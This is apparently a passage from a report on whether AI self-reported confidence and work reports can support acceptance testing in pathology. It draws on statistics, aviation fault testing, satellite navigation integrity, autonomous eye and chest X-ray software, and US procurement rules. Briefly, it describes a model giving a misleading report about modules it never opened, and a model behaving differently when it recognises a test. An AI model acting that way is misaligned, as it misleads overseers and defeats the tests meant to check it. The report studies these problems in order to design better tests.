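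Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), released in November 2026, tests this kind of consistency. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped in families of four close variants. The best five of the 18 models tested got between 96% and 98% right on a single attempt, and they solved every family when the scoring allowed for retries. But when a model had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants, those five solved an average of 85.8% of families. The highest score was 92.4%, which Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

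Retries brought these models to 100%, which could not have happened if they had failed the same families every time. Many of their errors must therefore depend on the attempt or the wording. A stated confidence of 97% doesn't show which kind of error to expect, since it would be perfectly calibrated for either of the two programs above.

Kelly and colleagues deliberately collected questions that models get wrong, keeping an initial question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. The exam's scores therefore don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. A pathology laboratory might care more that visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and that extra reasoning helped much less there than on text and symbols.

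Running each slide several times would measure repeatability without needing any diagnoses, but the extra runs don't count towards the 299. If the laboratory runs 75 slides four times each, it has 300 results but only 75 slides' worth of evidence about how the program will do on the next patient.

### Using confidence without trusting it

So far, stated confidence has only slightly reduced the number of slides pathologists must diagnose. It can reduce that number more when the laboratory wants to estimate the program's accuracy rather than prove that it exceeds some high figure. Suppose pathologists have diagnosed $n$ slides, the laboratory has another $N$ without diagnoses, and the program has stated its confidence on all of them. Averaging the confidences would rely entirely on the program's own claims about its accuracy. Using only the diagnosed slides would be safe but would ignore the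 information from the other $N$.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. Their method adapts an old technique from survey sampling to the predictions of machine-learning systems. For this purpose, the prediction is the program's confidence that its grade is right. With an adjustable weight $\lambda$, the estimate of accuracy is

$$\hat\theta=\bar y_n+\lambda\,(\bar c_N-\bar c_n),$$

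where $\bar y_n$ is the share of the diagnosed slides that the program got right, $\bar c_n$ is its average confidence on those slides, and $\bar c_N$ is its average confidence on the others. If the program was more confident on the diagnosed slides than on the rest, they were probably a little easier than usual, and the formula lowers the estimate.

In an earlier example, a program stated high confidence on 80% of its correct grades and 10% of its wrong ones, and it was right 90% of the time. High confidence counts as 1 and anything else as 0. Suppose pathologists diagnose 500 slides and find that the program graded 90% of them correctly. It stated high confidence on 73% of those 500 slides and on 70% of 10,000 other slides. The best weight is about 0.30, so the program's estimated accuracy is $90\%+0.30\times(70\%-73\%)\approx89.1\%$.

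The bracketed term in the formula averages zero over repeated samples because both sets of slides come from the same population, so the estimate is right on average however inaccurate the confidences are. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) states more generally that, for any fixed weight, the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are biased. If a maker trains its program to state ten points more confidence on every slide, both averages rise by ten points and the exaggeration cancels out.

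The confidences affect only the precision. Let $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_c$ be the standard deviations of correctness and confidence, and $r$ the correlation between them. The variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\sigma_y^2}{n}-\frac{2\lambda r\sigma_y\sigma_c}{n}+\lambda^2\sigma_c^2\left(\frac1n+\frac1N\right).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives the best weight, the same one that Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) derive in *PPI++*:

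$$\lambda^*=\frac{r\sigma_y}{\sigma_c}\cdot\frac{N}{n+N}.$$

Putting this back into the variance gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\sigma_y^2}{n}\left(1-\frac{r^2N}{n+N}\right).$$

The first factor is the variance from the diagnosed slides alone, and the bracket shows how much the confidences reduce it. Statisticians call a quantity used this way a control variate, and *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) identifies prediction-powered inference as a direct instance of the control variate method.

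Dividing $n$ by the bracket gives the effective sample size. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) defines this as the number of human-labelled cases that would give an equally narrow confidence interval without the predictions. For 500 diagnosed slides and 10,000 others, the results are:

| Correlation between confidence and correctness | What 500 diagnoses are worth |
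|---|---|
| 0 | 500 |
| 0.3 | 547 |
| 0.5 | 656 |
| 0.7 | 938 |

More undiagnosed slides would add almost nothing. With a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited supply would make the 500 diagnoses only as informative as 549. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the predictions reduce the number of labels a study needs by about $r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation. The reduction is 9% for a correlation of 0.3 and 49% for 0.7.

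Correlations as high as 0.7 are probably uncommon. The program in the example above has an AUROC of 0.85, better than most stated confidence in the experiments so far, but its correlation is only 0.47. That makes 500 diagnoses worth about 635. The agent that forecast its success on ten batches of slides had an AUROC of 0.62 and a correlation of 0.22, which would make 500 diagnoses worth 524. Agents' forecasts on hard coding tasks were mostly no better.

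Because the formula squares $r$, a program that is consistently more confident when wrong would help as much as one that is consistently more confident when right, though its weight would be negative. A program that always states 99% neither helps nor hurts.

### Where the method can fail

Both sets of slides have to be random samples from the population for which the laboratory wants to estimate accuracy. If the diagnosed slides come from last year's patients and the others from a new clinic, the two averages may differ for reasons other than chance, and this distribution shift can bias the estimate.

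The program also must not be able to tell which slides the pathologists will diagnose. In the example, if it recognised the 500 test slides and claimed high confidence on 80% of the others instead of 70%, the exaggeration would no longer cancel out and the estimate would rise by three points. For a similar reason, *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) requires predictions that are independent of the data used for the estimate. If the maker had tuned the program's confidence on the 500 diagnosed slides, that confidence would match correctness better on those slides than on the others.

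The laboratory usually has to estimate the best weight from the same diagnosed slides, which loses some precision. *PPI++* proves that the method with the best weight is at least as precise as using labels alone, but only for large samples. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that in small samples the method helps only if the correlation exceeds a certain level, and that with no correlation it always does slightly worse than labels alone. The loss would be tiny with 500 slides, but with 20 or 30 a laboratory would do better to ignore a weak signal.

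A more serious limitation for acceptance testing is that confidence scores help less when errors are rare. The program that was wrong on 100 of 10,000 slides gave lower confidence on 90 of its errors, and its AUROC was about 0.90. But nine out of ten of its low-confidence grades were right, so the correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.27. Using the confidence scores would make 500 diagnoses as informative as about 537 would be without them.

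If the program gets all 500 diagnosed slides right, the method doesn't work. Correctness doesn't vary in the sample, so the estimated weight is zero, the estimate is 100%, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero. The laboratory would have to go back to the zero-failure formula, which supports a claim of 99.4% with or without the confidences.

### Choosing which slides to diagnose

Confidence is more useful for deciding which slides the pathologists should check. A random sample of 500 from those 10,000 slides would include about 450 that the program marked "99% sure", nearly all of them right, and only about 50 from the doubtful group, which contains most of the errors. The laboratory could instead draw 250 at random from each group.

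It then has to reweight the results, because doubtful slides make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the total. If the laboratory selects slide $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, that slide stands for $1/\pi_i$ slides. With $e_i$ equal to 1 for a wrong grade and 0 for a right one, and $M$ slides in total, the estimate is

$$\text{error rate}\approx\frac1M\sum_{i\text{ in sample}}\frac{e_i}{\pi_i}.$$

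Each doubtful slide in the sample represents 4 slides, and each confident one represents 36. If the pathologists find 22 errors among the doubtful slides and none among the confident ones, the estimated error rate is $22\times4/10{,}000=0.88\%$. Without this weighting, the estimate would be 22 out of 500, or 4.4%, and the laboratory might reject a good program.

For this program, the even split cuts the variance by about two thirds, so the 500 diagnoses give about as precise an estimate as 1,440 random ones, compared with 537 for prediction-powered inference. The two methods can also be combined. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) cites a version in which the tester decides for each case whether to buy a label, to get the best estimate for the budget.

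The estimate is typically more accurate, but a guarantee takes just as much testing. A sample of 250 confident slides without an error rules out only an error rate above 1.2% in that group, and a single error among them would add 0.36 percentage points to the estimate. To show that the program is wrong on fewer than one confident slide in 1,000, the laboratory still needs to test 2,995 of them.

The laboratory needs to sample some confident slides, even though they rarely contain errors. If it skipped them, their selection probability would be zero, and no weighting could make up for their absence. Even if it diagnosed all 1,000 doubtful slides and found the 90 errors, the overall error rate could be anything from 0.9%, if every confident grade was right, to 90.9%, if every one was wrong. It could then narrow this range only by trusting the label, and would miss confident errors like the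 mislabelled carcinoma. If it instead checked 100 randomly chosen confident slides and all were graded correctly, that would rule out an error rate above 3% in that group.

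## How do other safety-critical fields accept machines that report on themselves?

Fighter jets, satellite navigation receivers and eye clinics already rely on machines that report their own faults, state limits on their own errors or decide which cases to refer to a person. Engineers and regulators count such reports only after measuring how often the machine misses a problem, sometimes by deliberately causing one.

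### Breaking the equipment on purpose

Built-in test equipment is hardware and software that checks the rest of an aircraft or weapon and reports faults to the crew or mechanics. Ideally it also identifies the failed part, so that a mechanic can replace it without searching. Under *MIL-STD-2165*, a US military standard, contractors must set requirements for detecting and locating faults, predict whether the design will meet them, and then demonstrate that it does.

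In a demonstration, a tester creates a fault, for example by disconnecting a circuit card, then runs the built-in test and records whether it reports the fault and names the right part. The tester knows the correct answer and doesn't have to wait for something to break. *MIL-STD-471A* (1973), a standard for demonstrating how easily mechanics can maintain equipment, includes tests with simulated faults. *AFGS-87219B Appendix A*, a US Air Force specification, also allows a maintenance demonstration as the final check on fault detection. By the zero-failure formula, detecting all of 149 inserted faults shows a detection rate of at least 98% with 95% confidence.

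Inserted faults can't measure false alarms, which occur when nothing is wrong. Testers have to count those in ordinary operation.

The F-35 fighter shows why both measurements matter. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, published these preliminary figures from February 2017 for two versions of the aircraft's software in DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*:

| | Required | Block 2B (older) | Block 3F (newer) |
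|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable failures correctly detected | 98% | 90% | 96% |
| Electronic faults traced to one component | 90% | 84% | 75% |
| Average flight hours between false alarms | 50 | 0.71 | 1.03 |
| False alarms per valid maintenance event | None set | 14 | 33 |

The newer software came close to the required detection rate, but it raised false alarms at almost 50 times the allowed rate. It produced 33 false alarms for every valid event, so a mechanic investigating its alarms would find a real fault about once in 34 attempts.

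The 98% requirement also covered only *detectable* failures. The newer software could detect 96% of the failures that would endanger a mission, and the programme had set no minimum for that share. If the software caught 96% of these detectable failures, it would catch about 92% of all failures that would endanger a mission. A maker could meet such a requirement by leaving the hardest faults off the list of detectable failures.

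Some of the figures rest on very little data. The older software produced three false alarms about flight safety in 2,634 flight hours, an average of one per 878 hours, and the newer software produced one in 430 hours. The requirement was no more than one per 450 hours, so the older software seems to pass and the newer to fail, but on the basis of only four false alarms in total.

The F-35 kept flying despite missing the requirements. The programme developed a filter to remove false alarms, though DOT&E expected the filter to fall short. One application in the aircraft's logistics system used fault codes to list some jets as unfit for missions, while another listed the same jets as fit. Testers had first noted this discrepancy in 2012.

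### A receiver that states its own margin of error

A pilot descending through cloud needs to know how far off the aircraft's calculated position might be. The receiver can't measure its actual error, so it calculates a protection level, a distance that the error should almost never exceed. The alert limit is the largest error that is safe for the manoeuvre. If the protection level is above the alert limit, the pilot is not allowed to rely on the calculated position for that manoeuvre, even if the actual error is small.

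The receiver relies on outside data to produce this bound. *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel* (Walter, Enge and DeCleene, 2012) explains that in the US system, WAAS, reference stations at precisely surveyed locations monitor the satellite signals. WAAS sends out corrections and confidence bounds, which the receiver combines with the positions of the satellites in view. The stations' known locations give the system a continuous supply of ground truth.

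Engineers check the bounds with a Stanford plot, which shows the actual error on the horizontal axis and the protection level on the vertical one. Every point below the diagonal is a case where the error exceeded the bound. In an example from the European Space Agency (ESA), the vertical alert limit is 50 metres, and the colours use a logarithmic scale, which keeps rare events visible among very common ones. For the same limit, the possible outcomes include:

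| Protection level | Actual error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 10 m | The pilot can use the system, and the bound is correct |
| 30 m | 40 m | The bound is wrong, but the error is still tolerable |
| 30 m | 60 m | The pilot relies on a dangerously wrong position |
| 70 m | 10 m | The system is unavailable, although the position is good |

ESA calls only the 60-metre error "hazardously misleading information". Walter and colleagues apply the term to any error above the protection level, so the 40-metre error would count too.

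According to ESA, international standards for satellite navigation define integrity as how far users can trust the system's information to be correct, including its ability to give timely warnings. *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*, by Renazé, Bourga and colleagues, defines the time to alert as the longest permitted delay between an error exceeding the protection level (the computed bound on position error) and the user receiving an alarm. For approaches guided down to 200 feet above the ground, the standards limit the probability of an error exceeding the protection level without an alarm in that time to between one and two in ten million per approach.

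The limit applies at the worst time and place where the system reports that it is available. A safe approach at one airport can't compensate for a risky one elsewhere. The earlier program that gave 70% confidence on every slide would fail this kind of rule, because it was right on only half of the hard ones. Engineers may average over a dangerous condition only if it is rare and nobody can predict or observe when it will happen. The trade magazine GPS World notes that this requirement makes the systems very conservative. A more cautious bound will exceed the alert limit more often.

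Showing a failure rate of one in ten million would take about 30 million flawless approaches under the worst conditions, far too many for flight tests. The US Federal Aviation Administration therefore set up a panel of experts from government, industry and Stanford University in 2000, after concerns about the original WAAS design. The panel relied on threat models, which describe the conditions that could push an error past its bound and how likely they are. One such condition is a solar storm that disturbs the satellite signals. Over two years, the panel changed several components that could not be shown to have the required integrity.

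The panel also required the system to be safe when a fault was slightly too small for its monitors to detect. Many other satellite systems instead assume nothing is wrong unless a check fails.

Estimates based on ordinary data can be far too low for the risk of large errors. Walter and colleagues illustrate this with 2,900 simulated errors that have a standard deviation of 1 and 100 that have a standard deviation of 2. Someone who fitted a single bell curve to all 3,000 would underestimate the chance of an error larger than 5 by a factor of about 200. To address this, the panel used physical knowledge of what causes errors, together with data from extreme conditions and simulations.

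This is still the kind of modelling that Butler and Finelli warned about, and its guarantee covers only the threats in the model. In *Limiting SBAS Spoofing* (2026), Walter explains that aircraft electronics completely trust the data from systems like WAAS, so an attacker who forged the signal could supply false positions. One proposed defence is to compare the corrected position with the uncorrected one.

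### Eye software that can decline a case

IDx-DR is software that family doctors' offices use to check photographs of the retina for more than mild diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. No doctor reviews the images. A separate algorithm first checks whether the photographs are good enough. If they aren't, the operator can retake them or use drops to widen the patient's pupils. If that fails, the software doesn't give a diagnosis.

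Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, froze the software before testing it on patients at ten clinics. Existing clinic staff took the photographs that the software assessed. For ground truth, expert photographers took more detailed images, which an outside reading centre graded. The trial recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes. These patients supplied 101 of the 198 diseased cases in the main analysis, so they served much the same purpose as inserted faults.

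The software had to exceed 85% sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it detects) and 82.5% specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). It achieved 87.2% and 90.7%, though the 95% interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%. A nearly identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on laboratory images, which is a reason not to accept a medical program on laboratory results alone.

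The trial also reported that the software declined to give a verdict on 33 of the 852 patients with a completed reference grading. Ten of the 33 had the disease. The reported sensitivity excludes these 33 patients. If all of them get a proper examination, 183 of the 208 patients with the disease are found, or 88%. If none of them does, 173 are found, or 83%. The difference matters because, as Abràmoff and colleagues note, fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations.

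The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, partly on the basis of this trial. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* notes that the manufacturer, rather than the doctor, takes on contractual liability, an arrangement it calls exceptional. A second system, EyeArt, received clearance in 2020.

IDx-DR refuses photographs based on their quality, so its refusals don't protect against the software misreading a clear photograph. Testers can score judgements of image quality separately. *Clinical validation of artificial intelligence algorithms* did this for another eye program and found 93% sensitivity and 91% specificity for these judgements.

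### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink selects the chest X-rays it can handle by looking for disease. It reports and signs off those it classifies as normal and sends the others to a radiologist, according to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*. It has been certified in Europe for autonomous use since 2022, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. Its developer, Oxipit, starts each installation by running the software on the hospital's past X-rays to estimate how many it can classify as normal with high certainty.

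In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested a commercial tool for this purpose on 1,529 X-rays. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal ones (99.1%), while the radiologists' original reports caught 72.3%, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. Only one of the ten misses was critical. But the tool called just 130 X-rays normal, so the ten misses were 7.7% of the cases it would have reported without a radiologist.

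A buyer needs both error rates. The table adds two other studies. One is *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), and the other is a study from India included in the review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026).

| | X-rays called normal | Of those, abnormal | Share of all abnormal X-rays missed | Share of "normal" verdicts that were wrong |
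|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | 130 | 10 | 0.9% | 7.7% |
| Schalekamp and colleagues, cautious threshold | 314 | 60 | 5.0% | 19.1% |
| Schalekamp and colleagues, default threshold | 753 | 311 | 26.1% | 41.3% |
| Indian study | 1,010,825 | 1,011 | 33.3% | 0.1% |

The Indian software was almost always right when it labelled an X-ray normal, yet it missed a third of the abnormal ones. Only 0.3% of the X-rays were abnormal, so a program that labelled every X-ray normal would have been right 99.7% of the time.

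In a study by Schalekamp and colleagues, the software's default setting would have cut the radiologists' workload by 36%, compared with 15% at a lower, more cautious threshold, but it passed 28 X-rays with urgent findings instead of four. Most of the other abnormalities it passed were harmless, such as old surgical wires. The software looked for ten kinds of abnormality and was not designed to certify X-rays as normal. One of the four urgent cases passed at the cautious setting was a mass near the centre of the chest, which the software may have missed because it searched only the upper part of that area for abnormalities.

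The number of misses doesn't show how serious they are. In a later study, Plesner's group set a tool to miss as many abnormal X-rays as the radiologists' reports had. The tool's errors were potentially more severe on average, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*, probably because radiologists also consider the patient's circumstances.

A hospital can measure such errors before anyone relies on the software by running a silent trial, in which the software reads current cases but does not affect patients' care. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a year-long silent trial at five British hospital sites. The software labelled 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays normal, and experts found 31 clinically significant misses among them. The published miss rate of 0.05% is a share of all X-rays. Among those the software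 labelled normal, the rate was 0.25%, or one in 400. The experts reviewed only cases where the software and the radiologist's report disagreed, so a tumour that both had missed would not have been counted.

Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use. That seems too broad, since only two of the eleven studies they reviewed were prospective and they rated five at high risk of bias. Approval has also been uneven. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, reports that the company Vara gained European certification in September 2026 for autonomous reports on normal breast screens. In the United States, the FDA gave breakthrough status in 2026 to software from Aidoc and Harrison.ai that drafts radiology reports, according to Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, and *Harrison.ai Receives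 FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). This status can speed up review but does not authorise a product for sale.

### Using the same tests on a language model

The machines in these examples make a specific claim about a limited set of cases, and someone has set a limit on how often the claim may be wrong. A laboratory could treat a language model the same way if it used the model for one narrow job, such as signing off prostate biopsies that show no tumour. The laboratory would keep the model version, prompt and slide type constant, then run a silent trial and count the tumours among the slides the model would have signed off.

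This would not require anyone to understand how the model produces its results. Most of IDx-DR's disease detectors are neural networks too, though each is designed to detect a kind of damage that eye doctors recognise. In *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, Carey describes a 2025 debate where a radiologist pointed out that pathologists don't recheck an automated white blood cell count.

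A laboratory could also test work reports by inserting faults. It might make ten slides in a batch of 200 unreadable, or cut the agent's access to the slides halfway through, and see whether the report mentions the problem. OverclaimBench, by contrast, left the agents' own tools working. If an agent reported the problem in all 59 sabotaged batches, the laboratory could claim with 95% confidence that the agent reports at least 95% of such faults. It would also need intact batches to count false alarms.

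Suppose 2% of batches have a fault, and the agent reports 96% of those faults but raises a false alarm on 5% of sound batches. In 1,000 batches, it would report about 19 of the 20 faults and raise 49 false alarms. About 28% of its warnings would be correct, but only about one of the 932 batches without a warning would contain a fault. The laboratory could reasonably use those reports to decide which batches to recheck.

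The argument against relying on such tests is that nobody can list the ways a language model may fail. Engineers can work out how each of an aircraft's known parts might break, and experts can study the physical causes of navigation errors. A language model might report unreadable slides perfectly but not report that it mixed up two patients, and a test with unreadable slides would not reveal this.

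A model may also recognise an inserted fault as a test and report it more reliably than a real one, whereas a circuit responds the same way whether a wire was disconnected deliberately or by accident. The laboratory can reduce this risk by copying faults that have occurred in normal use, but it can't rule it out. A model also has no equivalent of the surveyed stations that a protection level relies on, unless the laboratory keeps supplying slides with known diagnoses.

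Free text is harder to check than a number such as a protection level, which anyone who knows the true position can verify. A model can write a report that misleads the reader even though every sentence is true, as GPT-5.6 Terra did about the modules it had never opened. When the radiologist Eun Kyoung (Amy) Hong compared four generative models on chest X-rays, 28% to 67% of their output was acceptable and 5% to 55% contained hallucinations, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Hong wants zero hallucinations before software reads chest X-rays alone. That is a stricter standard than the one for IDx-DR, whose trial allowed it to miss some disease.

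These objections are much weaker for a fixed verdict on one kind of slide than for a written account of a long task. But the job has to stay narrow. A general-purpose model may grade a breast biopsy as readily as a prostate biopsy, without warning that the laboratory never tested it on breast biopsies. Something other than the model therefore has to enforce the limit, such as an ordering system that sends it only prostate slides. Similarly, in navigation, the flight procedure sets the alert limit, and the receiver can't raise it to make its own error bound acceptable.

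## What do current rules for buying and approving AI accept as evidence?

Rules for buying and approving AI rely on test results, and they differ mainly in who runs the tests. US law requires independent operational tests of major weapons. Civilian agencies, medical regulators and the European Union rely much more on tests that makers run themselves. None of these rules gives a model's statements about itself any special standing. Testers can score a model's stated confidence as an output, but they can't accept its claim to be reliable in place of that scoring.

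| | Who tests | On whose data | Use of the maker's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major US weapons | Military testers | For most AI, data the maker never sees | Help to plan the test and add to its results |
| US civilian agencies | The maker, plus the agency for high-impact uses | Largely the maker's | Main evidence on language models' accuracy and bias |
| US medical devices | The maker, or clinics working for it | The maker's, kept apart from training data | Main evidence, which the regulator reviews |
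| High-risk AI in the EU | Usually the maker | Usually the maker's | The maker must declare them to users |

### Weapons: test data the maker never sees

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how the US armed forces should run operational tests of AI-enabled systems. It divides the data into four sets. Developers train a model on the first and tune it on the second. They share the third with the testers, so that both measure the model the same way. The testers keep the fourth to themselves. It may not contain any case from the other three, and it should include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs as well as ordinary ones.

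The hidden set serves the same purpose as slides that a laboratory keeps from the maker, and the unfamiliar cases give some indication of how the model will perform under distribution shift. Testers must also plan for the hidden set to grow, and the programme needs criteria for when to retest a system after it enters service.

Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which covers operational testing in general, testers should use contractors' own data as much as possible. But they must first use a formal scoring process to decide whether the data are good enough, and they must review accepted data again if later hardware or software changes may have affected them. Testers must also run dedicated operational tests, whatever the contractor's data show. For a major weapon, trained operators must use a production-representative system under realistic combat conditions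 in these tests.

The manual lists accuracy, precision and recall as measures of a model's performance, but gives no role to a model's claims about its own reliability. It mentions questioning an AI system, which it calls "interrogation", only as one of the hostile techniques that testers should try when assessing whether a system can survive an attack.

A system's stated confidence could matter indirectly, because testers have to assess how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves the conditions in which it should perform well. If it displayed 95% confidence outside those conditions and was usually wrong, the testers would presumably record a fault.

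Federal law also limits contractors' role in testing. Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major weapon can't go beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed operational testing. The contractor's employees may not help run the test, except in the jobs they will do when the system is used in combat, such as maintenance. A contractor that helped develop the system may not help set the criteria for judging it. An assessment based only on computer models, simulation or programme documents doesn't count as the required test.

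A contractor therefore couldn't satisfy the law by submitting a model's account of its own abilities, because that account would be another document. The law is less clear about a contractor's model that helps to grade its own test. The ban on taking part covers persons whom the contractor employs, and a model is not a person. But a model that graded itself would give the contractor much the same influence over the result as an employee who took part in the test.

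### The systems these rules leave out

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, because procedures for testing such models are the most mature. It does not apply to generative AI, which writes text or makes images. The Pentagon intends to extend the manual when testing procedures for other kinds of AI are mature enough. The current version is meant for systems such as a program that only sorts slides into grades, and would not apply to a language model that also writes a report on them.

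The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) doesn't fill this gap. It is advisory, and it excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", such as a language model that proposes targets to an officer. The general rules on operational testing may still apply to the system that contains the model, but neither document explains how to test a model that can give a different answer and a different account of its confidence each time someone asks the same question.

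Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven system, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran. They argue that Pentagon policy has not kept up with how much the reliability of such models varies from task to task.

The guidebook describes task-based certification, which would suit language models. Testers approve a system only for tasks on which it has shown that it is trustworthy, and they add tasks as it proves itself, much as a trainee earns one qualification at a time. Konrad and colleagues propose something similar for AI in general. The approach would also suit self-reports, whose value varies from task to task.

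### Fewer testers and faster adoption

Applying these rules takes staff. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, approves the test plans for major weapons and reports to Congress on whether the tests were adequate. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number had risen to 45 by September.

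*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examines the effects of the cuts. The testing office had 265 programmes on its oversight list in fiscal 2024 and 173 a year later. Even with the shorter list, there are now nearly four programmes for each authorised position, up from about two. Some of those positions are administrative, so each tester's load was heavier than this in both years. The land warfare group went from 19 positions to 5, while the group that assesses cyber security lost one of its ten.

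Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing or because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, not because of the cuts. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to oversee, some in fields they did not know well, and that this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. GAO did not report a case in which this had happened.

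The Pentagon's "middle tier" pathway is a faster purchasing route that skips some of the usual steps. About 110 programmes are on it, and only 15 of them were on the office's list in February 2026. Military Times reports that staff warned the services could use such routes to avoid tests the law requires.

The results are now also harder for outsiders to see. On 30 July 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. The Pentagon called this a security measure, although in mid-August the files were still on the same website for anyone who knew the addresses. The office has previously published the F-35's false-alarm figures, for example. Without such reports, outsiders would have to rely much more on the manufacturer's account of how well a weapon detects its own faults. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative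 Donald Norcross complained in a letter that the Pentagon had given no analysis to justify the reorganisation (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

The Pentagon wants to adopt AI faster. According to Kane and Chaudhry, its January 2026 strategy calls for using leading models within 30 days of release. The strategy also set up a board that can waive requirements for testing, contracts and hiring unless they come from a statute. The board therefore can't waive section 4171, which is a statute, but it could probably waive the rule about hidden test data, which is in a manual. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 repeated the 30-day target and also called for reliable and controllable AI, but it didn't name an office to ensure this or direct money to the work.

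The Pentagon's office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions in February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI that month, and GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the staff shortage.

### Civilian agencies: the vendor's paperwork

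The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for civilian agencies. OMB's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tells agencies to buy systems that are "fit for purpose and deliver consistent results" and to monitor how they perform, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation*. A companion memorandum requires agencies to test AI before they use it for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety.

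OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* added requirements for language models in December 2025, carrying out an executive order against what the president called "woke AI". GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* explains that vendors must supply model or system cards that describe the training process, the steps taken against known risks, and scores on benchmarks for accuracy and bias. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies, and the memorandum expires after two years.

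The vendor can produce this evidence itself. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate their own products and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The law firm Crowell's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the memorandum doesn't ban any particular model and only requires vendors to provide information. The memorandum also exempts the Pentagon's national security systems, so a language model in those systems can fall outside both the memorandum and the Pentagon's manual on testing AI.

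A system card is much better evidence than a model's description of itself, because it reports measurements. But a government hospital that received one would learn only how the model did on questions the vendor chose. Claude Fable 5's results in its maker's test and in OverclaimBench show how much that choice can matter. If the hospital wanted to use the model's stated confidence to decide which slides a pathologist should see, it would need results on its own slides, which a bias benchmark wouldn't supply.

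Agencies could reduce testing costs by sharing results. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that federal use of AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, and it urges agencies to collect what they learn from one purchase and apply it to the next.

### Medical devices and the EU

The US Food and Drug Administration doesn't normally test medical software itself. The maker designs a study, runs it or pays clinics to run it, and submits the results. FDA reviewers then decide whether the evidence supports the software's intended use. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asked makers of AI-enabled devices to keep their test data independent of their training data and to report results for relevant patient groups as well as overall.

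The maker's figures therefore count for more here than in a weapons test. They are credible because of the study's design, such as the frozen software and outside reading centre in the IDx-DR trial. A percentage displayed beside a diagnosis would presumably need similar evidence, since doctors would act on it.

The FDA has also partly addressed the problem of updates. Under guidance it finalized in December 2024, a maker can ask for advance approval of planned changes if it describes each change and how it will test it. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan fall under the usual rules, so a provider can't simply replace the model inside an approved device with a newer one.

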